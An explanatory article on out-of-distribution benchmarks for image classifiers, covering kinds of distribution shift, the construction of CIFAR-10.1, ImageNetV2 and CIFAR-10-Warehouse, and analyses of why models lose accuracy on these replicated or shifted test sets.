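# Out-of-distribution benchmarks: how shifted test sets are built, what they measure, and how comparisons on them go wrong

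## What it means to test a model out of distribution

An out-of-distribution benchmark is a test set, or a collection of test sets, whose data differ in source or collection method from the data used to train a machine-learning model. In ordinary testing, a team gathers one large dataset, sets part of it aside at random, trains the model on the rest and reports the score on the part set aside. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind, but models are rarely used only on that kind. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples: a kitchen robot has to work in homes its makers never saw, and software that reads satellite images has to work on next year's images too. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

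### Distributions, test sets and sampling error

A data distribution assigns a probability to every example that a source of data could produce. For a classifier, an example is a pair of an input x (the picture) and a label y (the word "frog"), and the distribution is a function P(x, y). Nobody can write that function down for photographs. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) assume that a distribution exists behind a dataset, and concede that researchers usually lack a precise definition of it. Researchers can describe the procedure for collecting the data, including the search engines, the keywords, the annotators and their instructions. So in practice "the same distribution" means the same source and the same procedure, and data that share both with a model's training data are in-distribution (ID).

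The model learns from a training set of example pairs and is tested on a further sample held back from training. Most training adjusts the model f to minimise its average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average stands in for the "risk", which is the expected loss over the whole distribution and cannot be computed. This works well enough when the test data come from the training distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that ERM may fail severely when they do not. It can fail because the model may learn any regularity that lowers the average loss, including one that holds only in the source of the training data.

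Accuracy is the share of examples that a model labels correctly. Accuracy on a test set estimates the probability that the model will correctly label a fresh example from the same distribution, and a confidence interval expresses the error that comes from using a finite sample. Suppose a model labels 1,800 of 2,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Recht and colleagues compute a 95% interval of 88.6% to 91.3% for this case. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, which includes every true accuracy that would give at least a 2.5% chance of 1,800 or more correct labels and at least a 2.5% chance of 1,800 or fewer. The interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so at 10,000 images the margin around 90% is still about 0.6 points either way. A half-point gap between two models on 2,000 images is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate, unless someone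 compares them image by image.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled for the test set. It is valid only if the model does not depend on the test set, which becomes less plausible when researchers spend years choosing models by their scores on the same images. The test images must also come from the distribution that matters to the user. If they don't, collecting more of them only narrows the interval around the model's performance on a different distribution.

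### A relation between two datasets

A test set is out of distribution (OOD), as opposed to ID, when it comes from a different source than the training data or was produced by a different procedure. Miller and colleagues write D for the training distribution and D′ for the other distribution they test on. A dataset is OOD only relative to a particular training distribution. The same 10,000 test photographs can be ID for a network trained on other images from the same collection and OOD for a network that learned the same classes from cartoons. For a model trained on a large part of the web, it may be hard to say whether the photographs are ID or OOD.

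*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for the related task of out-of-distribution detection, found no mathematical definition of "out of distribution" in the earlier literature, including the seminal papers. It supplied a definition that is always relative to a reference distribution.

The definition is also very permissive, because any difference between D and D′ qualifies, however slight. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) criticises it and separates four kinds of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions). Farquhar and Gal reasonably worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. No model can succeed on test distributions that have no resemblance to the training data. The shifts of interest lie between that extreme and the slightest differences, so a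 claim that a model is "robust" has little content until someone names the shift.

### Inputs, label frequencies, and the link between them

The distribution of pairs (x, y) can be factored in two ways, as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) or as P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y). The usual names for kinds of shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses, are based on which factor has changed.

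In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of labels given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested only on cartoons, where the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

In **label shift**, the label frequencies P(y) change while the distribution of examples within each label, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, someone might move a wildlife camera from a wood where foxes and badgers pass equally often to one where 90% of the visitors are foxes. The animals look the same in both woods, and a fox is still as likely as a badger to appear as an unreadable blur. A model that labels every such blur "badger" is wrong on half of them in the first wood and 90% of them in the second.

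In **concept shift**, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so the same input deserves a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a moving threshold. If a shop first counts reviews of three stars and up as positive, and later only those of four and up, the correct label for a three-star review flips even though its text stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which every label in a two-class task is reversed. A model that was right 95% of the time is then right 5% of the time, but it would be odd to treat this drop as a flaw in the model. Only new labelled examples can reveal that the labelling convention has changed, so a test of generalisation normally keeps the classes and their meaning fixed. It can do so only approximately, since new annotators may draw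 the line between "truck" and "not a truck" slightly differently.

Real shifts seldom fit neatly into these categories. A widely used taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, restated in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), has a fourth class called "other". The classification also depends on how much of the input the model receives, and the same paper gives examples in which covariate shift no longer holds once information is lost. Suppose a distant aircraft and a distant gull are easy to tell apart in sharp photographs, but both become the same grey smudge when the photographs are shrunk. If the new data contain more aircraft, the link between sharp photograph and label is unchanged, but the smudge is now more likely to be an airplane than it was before.

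A model can fail out of distribution because it relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for tabular data, gives an example in which the true rule is Y = cos(X). Another column, C, always equals Y in the training rows but not in the test rows. A model that learned to copy C predicts every training label correctly and fails on the test, although Y = cos(X) holds in both. Following an earlier benchmark, the paper calls this change a correlation shift. It contrasts this with diversity shift, where the test inputs come from a region that the training set never covered but the process that generates the labels stays the same.

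### Natural shift, synthetic shift and two neighbouring problems

Shifts also differ in origin. A natural shift comes from differences in how people produced or collected real data, such as a different camera, country or search query. A synthetic shift comes from a program that alters existing examples, for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if nobody altered the images. This definition includes unaltered photographs that someone picked because a particular network got them wrong, which stretches the usual meaning of "natural" a good deal.

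Synthetic shifts are easy to create because the images keep their original labels and the designer can adjust the amount of noise. Natural shifts usually need new images and new labels, and a drop in accuracy is evidence against a model only if the new labels are correct. For natural shifts, Taori and colleagues therefore used only test sets whose labels humans had thoroughly reviewed. The main reason to distinguish the two kinds of shift is their finding, across 204 models and 213 test conditions, that robustness to the synthetic shifts then in use often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The models date from 2020, but the result shows that testing on artificial noise can't replace testing on new photographs.

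Adversarial examples are synthetic shifts, but an experimenter computes each alteration to make a particular model fail, whereas artificial fog is the same for every model. The size of the alteration is strictly limited. In one of the settings that Taori and colleagues used, no colour value could change by more than 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256. The resulting score measures the worst case within that limit, which matters a great deal for security but is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on images from a different camera.

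OOD detection is a different task from OOD generalisation, despite the similar name. A detector has to flag unfamiliar inputs rather than classify them. For example, if a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane, neither label is right, so the best outcome is a refusal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that most work on detection uses "out-of-distribution" to mean "outside the known labels". In OOD generalisation, every test image belongs to a known class, and the model has to identify that class.

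A model that classifies images well may still be poor at detecting images from classes it wasn't trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs as out of distribution. A standard detection method scored 0.537 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Telling the three training classes apart didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network hadn't learned them.

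### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Much of the work on natural shift starts from two image datasets. One of them, CIFAR-10, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky built it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test set consists of exactly 1,000 randomly selected images from each class, and the other 50,000 images are for training. Because the split is random, the test set is in-distribution for any model trained on those 50,000 images.

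The images came from a much larger and messier collection, Tiny Images. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, fed every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, to seven image search engines over eight months. After removing blank images and duplicates within each word, they had 79,302,017 pictures, which they stored at 32 by 32 pixels. They labelled each picture with its search word, which was often wrong. In a hand-checked sample, label accuracy settled at around 44% beyond the first hundred results. They also noted that web images have biases, such as objects that sit in the centre and fill much of the frame.

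To build CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, the researchers listed keywords for each class, including narrower terms from WordNet, and paid students to select good images from the results. The students' written rules required one prominent object per picture and excluded line drawings and cartoons. The researchers then checked the labels and removed near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 remains in use, but The Next Web (2020) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had withdrawn Tiny Images, which contained derogatory terms as categories, and had asked researchers to delete their copies.

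ImageNet is bigger and closer to ordinary photography. The full collection has about 15 million web images in roughly 22,000 categories, labeled by crowd workers. Most research uses the version made for an annual competition, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

### Is an airliner out of distribution?

Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to the keyword that had produced it in Tiny Images. The most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", which accounts for 0.92% of the whole dataset, or about 550 pictures. "Stealth fighter" came third, and "airliner" accounts for 0.61%. An airliner, which most people picture when they hear "airplane", might therefore seem to be outside the training distribution of a model trained on CIFAR-10.

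A picture of an airliner could easily have been in the training set. Going by the keywords, CIFAR-10 contains about 2,000 pictures of civil jets, which is 3.4% of the dataset and about a third of the airplane class. Many of them are listed under "airbus", "jetliner", "twinjet" or one of two spellings of "jumbo jet" rather than "airliner".

A single photograph can't be classified as ID or OOD, because the terms describe how a set of data was produced. If a test set for the airplane class contains only civil jets, each picture could pass for a CIFAR-10 image, but the set as a whole is OOD. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists this as sub-population shift, where the distribution is a mixture of parts, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and the weights αᵢ change while the parts pᵢ stay the same. Changing the weights alone can change a model's score. Suppose a model is right on 98% of civil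 jets and 92% of other aircraft. If civil jets make up 34% of the class, its accuracy on airplanes is 94%. Its accuracy is 98% on a set of only civil jets and 92% on a set with none.

The images within each category can also change, even if the mix of categories stays the same. Phone photos of airliners taken through a terminal window and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels would be OOD even in the right proportion to stealth bombers, because CIFAR-10's images were found through search engines in the 2000s and selected by students following an instruction sheet. A new test set that is as nearly ID as possible therefore has to control both the mix and the selection. When Recht and colleagues collected new images for the ten classes, they matched the mix keyword by keyword, including a 0.94% share for stealth bombers.

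## Remaking a test set by repeating its original recipe

Dataset replication means collecting a new test set by repeating the original dataset's procedure as closely as possible, with the same source, search terms and annotator instructions. By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy on the same 10,000 test images, so some of the reported progress might have applied only to those images. Recht and colleagues built a replication to test this. They compared it to recruiting new participants for a medical study rather than rerunning the analysis on the old data.

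A second random sample from the original collection, kept hidden from the start, would have made a cleaner test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* but knew of no such sample for either dataset. A replication is the next best option, but a lower score on it may come from some difference in the new data, even if the old score was accurate.

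### Building CIFAR-10.1

Recht and colleagues later released their new CIFAR-10 test set as CIFAR-10.1. To build it, they traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword by finding its exact copy in Tiny Images, then kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. These 250 keywords cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. Rare keywords might have made the new set harder, since the training set had few examples of them.

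Two of the authors then divided the work as the original students and researchers had. For each keyword, Author A looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images and picked similar ones from the pictures left over in Tiny Images, following the students' instruction sheet. Author B reviewed all of the roughly 9,000 candidates and threw out any that were unclear or broke the rules. When a keyword had too few images left, Author A went back for more. Author A had to go through every available picture for only one keyword, "alley cat", which makes up less than 0.3% of CIFAR-10.

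They drew about 2,000 images at random from the approved candidates, matching CIFAR-10's keyword frequencies. They kept the set small because a larger one would have run out of good images for some keywords and had to include doubtful ones. They then inspected the ten nearest neighbours of each new image and removed near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and all of CIFAR-10. They drew replacements and repeated the check until no near-duplicates turned up.

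The researchers remaking the test set ran no classifier on the images until the set was final. Otherwise they might have kept or dropped images according to how existing models classified them, even without meaning to.

### Every model lost accuracy

Recht and colleagues tested 30 models, from methods that predate deep learning to the best published networks of the time. All of them did about 4 to 15 percentage points worse on the new images. The table shows five of the 30, and the last column is the new error rate divided by the old one.

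| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Fall (points) | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Random features (32k) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 1.9 |

The ranking hardly changed, and no model moved more than four places. A straight line fit the relation well: new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.5%, so a model one point ahead on the old test was typically about 1.6 points ahead on the new one. Shake-Shake with Cutout led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.8 on CIFAR-10.1. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, added about 0.1 points to Shake-Shake's old score and about 1.5 to its new one.

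Whether the better models were also more robust depends on the measure. They lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates grew by a larger factor, in a few cases tripling. In 2019 the team repeated the test with 34 models, including newer ones, and found a slope of 1.69. The best model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%.

### Testing the explanations

**Sampling error**, the simplest explanation, is too small to account for the eight-point fall. With about 2,000 images, the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way, and chance is even less likely to produce such a fall across all 30 models.

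Near-duplicates might have inflated the original test scores. About 800 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images show the same object in the same pose as another CIFAR-10 image, with at most small changes in zoom, colour or position. Most models get 99% to 100% of these right. Recht and colleagues estimated the effect for a model with 93% overall accuracy. If the model classifies all the near-duplicates correctly, its accuracy a on the other images satisfies 0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08 × 1.0, so a is about 92.4%. Near-duplicates therefore raise this model's accuracy by about 0.6 points, and the effect is at most 1 point in general.

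Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, separately found duplicates for only 3.25% of the test images. The two teams searched differently and judged by eye whether images were duplicates or only similar, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test images with new ones from Tiny Images and retested six networks. Error rose by 0.41 points on average, and only two networks swapped ranks.

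**Retuning** tests whether the models' training settings suited the old test images too closely. The team tried seven learning rates, five amounts of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on a VGG network. The best combination raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%, a gain of 0.6 points before rounding. That figure overstates the benefit of retuning, because the team chose the combination by its score on the new images.

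**Training on half the new set** should help if the new images differ in a way that a network can learn. They added 1,010 new images to the training set and tested on the other 1,011. Accuracy was 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another, against 84.9% without the extra images. This result rules out less than the others because the added images made up only 2% of the training data and a test on 1,011 images has a margin of error of about 2 points. It counts against a large, easily learned difference, but the network may have needed more examples.

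Cross-validation checks whether the original test images were an unusually easy sample. The researchers mixed them into four fifths of the training images, trained on the mixture and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five held-out parts, in line with its score on the original test set, but 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Two stronger networks showed the same pattern. So the original test set is typical of CIFAR-10, and the new images differ from CIFAR-10 as a whole.

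One known mismatch also had little effect. Ships were under-represented among the most common keywords, so they appeared in only 8% of the new images instead of 10%. Using an exactly balanced version raised the weaker models' accuracy by about 0.3 points and did not change the best model's drop in accuracy.

### Harder for the networks, though hardly for people

The remaining possible explanation is a subtle difference in the images. Nine graduate students labelled the roughly 5% of images in each set that the most models had misclassified, without knowing which set each image came from. On average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. The team also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Both experiments are small, and Recht and colleagues call the human one preliminary. Neither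 detected the difference, though it was enough to double an ordinary network's error rate.

Barz and Denzler's replacement images provide a check from a different team. Their ResNet-110 made no errors on test images with duplicates in the training set. After they replaced 325 of these images, its error rate on the 10,000 test images rose from 5.26% to 5.77%. With 51 more mistakes, it must have misclassified about 16% of the replacements, compared with about 5% of the images that stayed. In Recht and colleagues' test, a ResNet-110 misclassified 14.8% of CIFAR-10.1. Barz and Denzler's sample is small, and they accepted only pictures without a close match in CIFAR-10, but the agreement suggests that the drop in accuracy has little to do with the taste of two particular authors. The students who chose CIFAR-10's images in the 2000s may have taken the clearest pictures first. Recht and colleagues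 kept their set small to limit this effect, but they could not rule it out.

CIFAR-10.2 is a second replication, by a mostly different team. Lu, Nott and colleagues report in *CIFAR 10.2* that it has 2,000 test images and 10,000 training images, all from Tiny Images and each listed with its keyword. Researchers can use the training images to check whether the new test images are still hard for a model trained on the new data. Miller and colleagues evaluated 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on both replications. After rescaling the accuracies, they found that a straight line accounts for 99.5% of the variance on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.2.

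Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, looked for the hard images directly. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, averaged the probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ that the networks gave the ten classes. The entropy of that average, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, is zero if all the networks are certain of the same class and about 2.3 if the average probabilities are equal. An image's "confusion score" is this entropy averaged over the course of training. The mean score was 0.357 for the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.550 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.538 for CIFAR-10.2, and the networks' accuracies were 83%, 71% and 69% respectively.

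Most of the fall came from images with high scores, such as grey-scale pictures, objects in odd colours and airplanes with neither wings nor tail in view. This does little to explain the fall, because the score comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and so will be high wherever such networks do badly. But it does show that the replications contain more of the kinds of image that were already hard in the original test set.

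### Did researchers overfit the test set?

A model can overfit its training set by memorising the examples. Overfitting to a test set happens through researchers, who try many designs and keep those that score well on the test images. Over time, the scores come to overstate accuracy on new data from the same distribution.

Recht and colleagues separate this effect from the others with an identity. Let L be a model's error rate, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the distributions behind them. Then

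L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of overfitting to the old test set, the second is the effect of the difference between distributions, and the third is sampling error in the new set.

1. Sampling error is too small to explain the falls, so they come from overfitting, from a difference in distribution, or from both.
2. Later models are the product of more rounds of selection on the old test set than earlier models, and they score higher on it.
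3. If this selection had inflated the scores, it would have inflated those of the later models most. Part of every gain on the old set would then disappear on the new one, and the fitted line would have a slope below 1.
4. The slope is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 on ImageNet.
5. Overfitting that grows with reuse is therefore an unlikely cause, which leaves the difference in distribution as the main one.

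The argument depends most on the third premise. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might have lowered every model's accuracy by roughly the same number of points, which would not change the slope. The cross-validation results make that less likely. Researchers had picked these designs by their scores on the official test images, while the held-out fifths had served only as training data. If the test scores were inflated, accuracy on the fifths should have been lower, and it wasn't. This is good evidence but not proof, because the check covers only three networks and some researchers will have tuned on parts of the training set too.

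A shift that hurts weak models more than strong ones could also hide a moderate amount of overfitting, because it raises the slope while overfitting lowers it. The size of the accuracy drops limits how much it could hide. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points in total, so unless the new images were easier than the old ones, overfitting can't have inflated its score by much more than that.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse of the test set did so little damage, but find little evidence to choose between them. The first, from work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt on machine-learning competitions, is that researchers use a test set in a restricted way, mostly to check whether a new model beats the old record, and so learn little about individual images. The second is that the models in use are so similar that choosing among them can't exploit the quirks of one test set.

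### ImageNetV2 and its three versions

CIFAR-10 models might have been fragile because the dataset's images are tiny. Recht and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 24 times as many training images and 100 times as many pixels per image. They replicated its validation set, which most papers use for testing and which comes almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr with the same WordNet terms, mainly for photos from the year after ImageNet's collection ended in July 2012. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have relied on a model trained on ImageNet. They gathered 208,145 candidate images.

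Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The original ImageNet team had used similar votes but had not published the threshold for each class, and nobody could rehire the same workers from 2010 to 2012. Recht and colleagues therefore mixed some original validation images into the grids to measure how often their own workers selected them.

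They built three test sets from the same pool, each with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. For MatchedFrequency, they sorted each class's original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. For Threshold0.7, they drew from the images that at least 70% of workers had ticked. For TopImages, they took the ten most-ticked images in each class. They reviewed all three sets by hand and removed mislabeled images. The table gives the average change in top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first guess is right) relative to the original validation set. The last column gives the scores of ResNet-50, a common network, from *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022).

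| Version | Mean selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 78.1% |

"ImageNetV2" without further detail usually means the MatchedFrequency version. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it but mostly kept their ranking, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The fitted line was new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%. More data and larger images had not made the models noticeably more robust.

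The three versions come from one pool of images that passed the same review, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. Accuracy varied by about as much among all the convolutional networks the team tested that improved on AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012. An accuracy on "ImageNet images" therefore means little without the rule used to select the images.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of the drop in accuracy. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) used agreement among trained models to correct 292 labels in MatchedFrequency (2.9% of the set) and remove 524 images (5.2%). Some of these images may be hard rather than mislabelled, since the models used to find errors were ImageNet models. The original validation set contains similar labelling errors, which would cancel part of the effect when the two sets are compared.

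### How noisy votes made the new images harder

The matched version had a mean selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 that the same workers gave the original images. The new images were no harder by that measure, but accuracy still fell by 12 points.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trace most of the fall to the matching itself. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, which is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Suppose a raw Flickr photo and an ImageNet photo both score 0.75. Most raw Flickr photos have low true frequencies, so the Flickr photo's score is probably too high. The ImageNet photo's true frequency is probably higher, because ImageNet photos had already passed a quality filter. Matching photos by their measured scores therefore tends to fill the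 new set with images that have lower true frequencies than the ImageNet images they are matched to.

In their analogy, one pile of coins is rigged to always land heads and another is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. These coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, but another ten flips would reveal the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple model in which the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, in ImageNet. If n workers vote on each image, matching produces a mixture:

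n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 10/14 of the mixture, or about 71%, has the intended distribution, and the other 29% is like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers, the intended share rises to about 91%. Only an infinite number of votes would remove the bias completely.

They found the bias in Recht and colleagues' own data. When they matched images using five votes each and held out the other votes, the chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching but 0.69 on the held-out votes. In another test, before matching, they removed from the pool the images that few of the held-out workers had ticked. The resulting set had almost the same measured frequencies, but models scored about 3 points higher on it. If matching worked as intended, changing the starting pool would not have affected the scores.

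To estimate the size of the effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, reversing the earlier order. They then reweighted the new set so that its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. With the raw 40-vote averages, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for bias in small samples, reduced it to 4.6, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, biased matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

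The bias appears in the original votes, which is strong evidence that it exists. Its size is less certain, because the new workers were better paid and had to have a good record on the site, and because the 3.6 figure depends on the form of the fitted model. But even the crudest of the three estimates removes half of the fall.

The correction also affects the argument about overfitting, because it lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09). Later models still show no clear sign of diminishing returns, but the slope no longer supports the claim that their gains are larger on the new ImageNet data than on the original. This objection doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 result, because Recht and colleagues matched that set by keyword, and a picture's keyword is known exactly.

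The two teams disagree less than the size of the correction suggests. Recht and colleagues had already guessed that small variations in annotation caused the drops in accuracy, and had shown how sensitive models are to selection frequency. In 2021, Miller and colleagues, who include Ludwig Schmidt of the original team, still attributed the shift to subtle differences in how the datasets were built. ImageNetV2 remains a usable OOD test under either explanation. But Engstrom and colleagues undermine the reading of its 12-point drop as the loss to expect on fresh images of equal quality.

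They also suggest reasons for the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers tick more images than others regardless of what the images show, and the correction doesn't account for this noise. Workers in the 2010s may also have judged images by slightly different standards from one study to the next. The original ImageNet images then have an advantage, because both the first workers and the later ones accepted them, while only the later workers accepted the new images. More votes from today's workers would not remove that advantage. Genuine distribution shift and some overfitting may also account for part of the remainder, but Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two.

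## Collecting the CIFAR-10 classes again from the web and from image generators

A replication changes as little as possible, so it can only test small shifts. To test larger ones, researchers have kept CIFAR-10's ten labels and collected new images from other sources. Because the labels are the same, they can test a model trained on CIFAR-10 without modifying it. However, many properties of the images change at once, so it is hard to trace a drop in accuracy to any one of them.

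### Pictures from ImageNet and Flickr

In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) matched each CIFAR-10 class to a group of ImageNet categories and drew 21,000 images at random from each group. They shrank these to 32 by 32 pixels, added all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and split the resulting 270,000 into equal training, validation and test sets. They warn that the dataset is noisier than CIFAR-10, with objects that may be off-centre and some cows and goats in the deer class.

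CINIC-10 is easy to misuse as an OOD test because it contains all of CIFAR-10. Its 90,000 test images include the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 from the CIFAR-10 training set. The other 70,000 come from ImageNet. Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10 is right on all of its training images, 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 70% of the ImageNet images. It would score 76% on the full CINIC-10 test set, six points above its accuracy on the ImageNet images. The filenames show where each image came from, so researchers can and should test on the ImageNet images alone.

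STL-10 also takes its images from ImageNet but keeps them at 96 by 96 pixels. Stanford University, which hosts the dataset, describes it as a resource for learning from unlabelled images, so OOD testing is a secondary use. The class list in *stl10 datset*, a catalogue page, has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. That leaves nine shared classes with 800 test images each, and researchers have to decide how to handle "frog" predictions from a CIFAR-10 model.

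In *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) built CIFAR-10-F by searching Flickr for the ten class names and making one test set for each year from 2001 to 2020. Flickr only opened in 2004, so the earliest years presumably refer to when the photographs were taken. They made the 20 sets to study accuracy prediction, the task of estimating a model's accuracy on unlabeled data. According to *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023), the DataCV Challenge, a competition on this task, used the sets as validation data.

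### The 180 sets of CIFAR-10-Warehouse

Two of the same researchers then helped build a much larger collection, CIFAR-10-Warehouse, or CIFAR-10-W (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023). The team wanted a test with many domains. A domain is a group of examples that researchers treat as coming from one distribution. PACS and DomainNet, two common benchmarks with real images, have only four and six domains. Benchmarks with dozens of domains mostly consisted of one set of images altered by different corruptions, such as noise and blur.

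CIFAR-10-W has 608,691 images in 180 sets, and each set covers all ten classes. For 143 of the sets, the team searched seven sites for the class names, using each site's colour filter, so one set might hold the "red" results from Bing for all ten classes. On four of the sites, they repeated the searches with the word "cartoon" added. They generated the other 37 sets from written prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

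| Source | How the team varied the images | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Bing, Baidu, 360, Sogou | 12 colours each | 60 |
| Flickr | 15 colours | 15 |
| Pexels (stock photographs) | 20 colours | 20 |
| Google, Bing, Baidu, 360 | 12 colours each, plus "cartoon" | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion, photographs | 12 colours | 12 |
| Stable Diffusion, cartoons | 12 colours | 12 |
| Stable Diffusion, unusual scenes | 13 prompts | 13 |

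The prompts for the unusual scenes describe each class in a cage, on a table, painted on a T-shirt, folded from paper, built from Lego and so on. How strange these scenes are varies by class within the set. A ship in a cage fits Sun and colleagues' description of combinations that do not naturally occur together, but a bird in a cage or a cat on a table is an ordinary photograph.

The team removed unsuitable pictures from every set and blurred faces and licence plates to protect privacy, all by hand. The blurring should make little difference to a classifier that sees the whole picture at 32 by 32 pixels. The collection lists its images at 224 by 224 pixels, and the team shrank them to 32 by 32 to test classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They also ran some tests at the larger size with classifiers trained on CINIC-10, and suggest that the extra detail makes the classes easier to tell apart.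 A score on one of these sets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

The sets have between 300 and 8,000 images, and most have between 1,000 and 6,000. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of sampling error is about ±4.5 points on the smallest set and ±0.9 on the largest.

### What replication had held fixed

The table compares the procedure with that of CIFAR-10.1, the replication by Recht and colleagues.

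| Step | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-W |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Unused pictures from Tiny Images | Seven search sites and one image generator |
| Search terms | 250 keywords in CIFAR-10's proportions | Ten class names, with colours and styles |
| Cartoons | Excluded | 60 of the 180 sets |
| Selection | One author picked by the students' rules, another reviewed | Manual removal of noisy images |
| Near-duplicates | Removed, including matches with CIFAR-10 | No check described |
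| Class balance | Nearly even | Moderately uneven |

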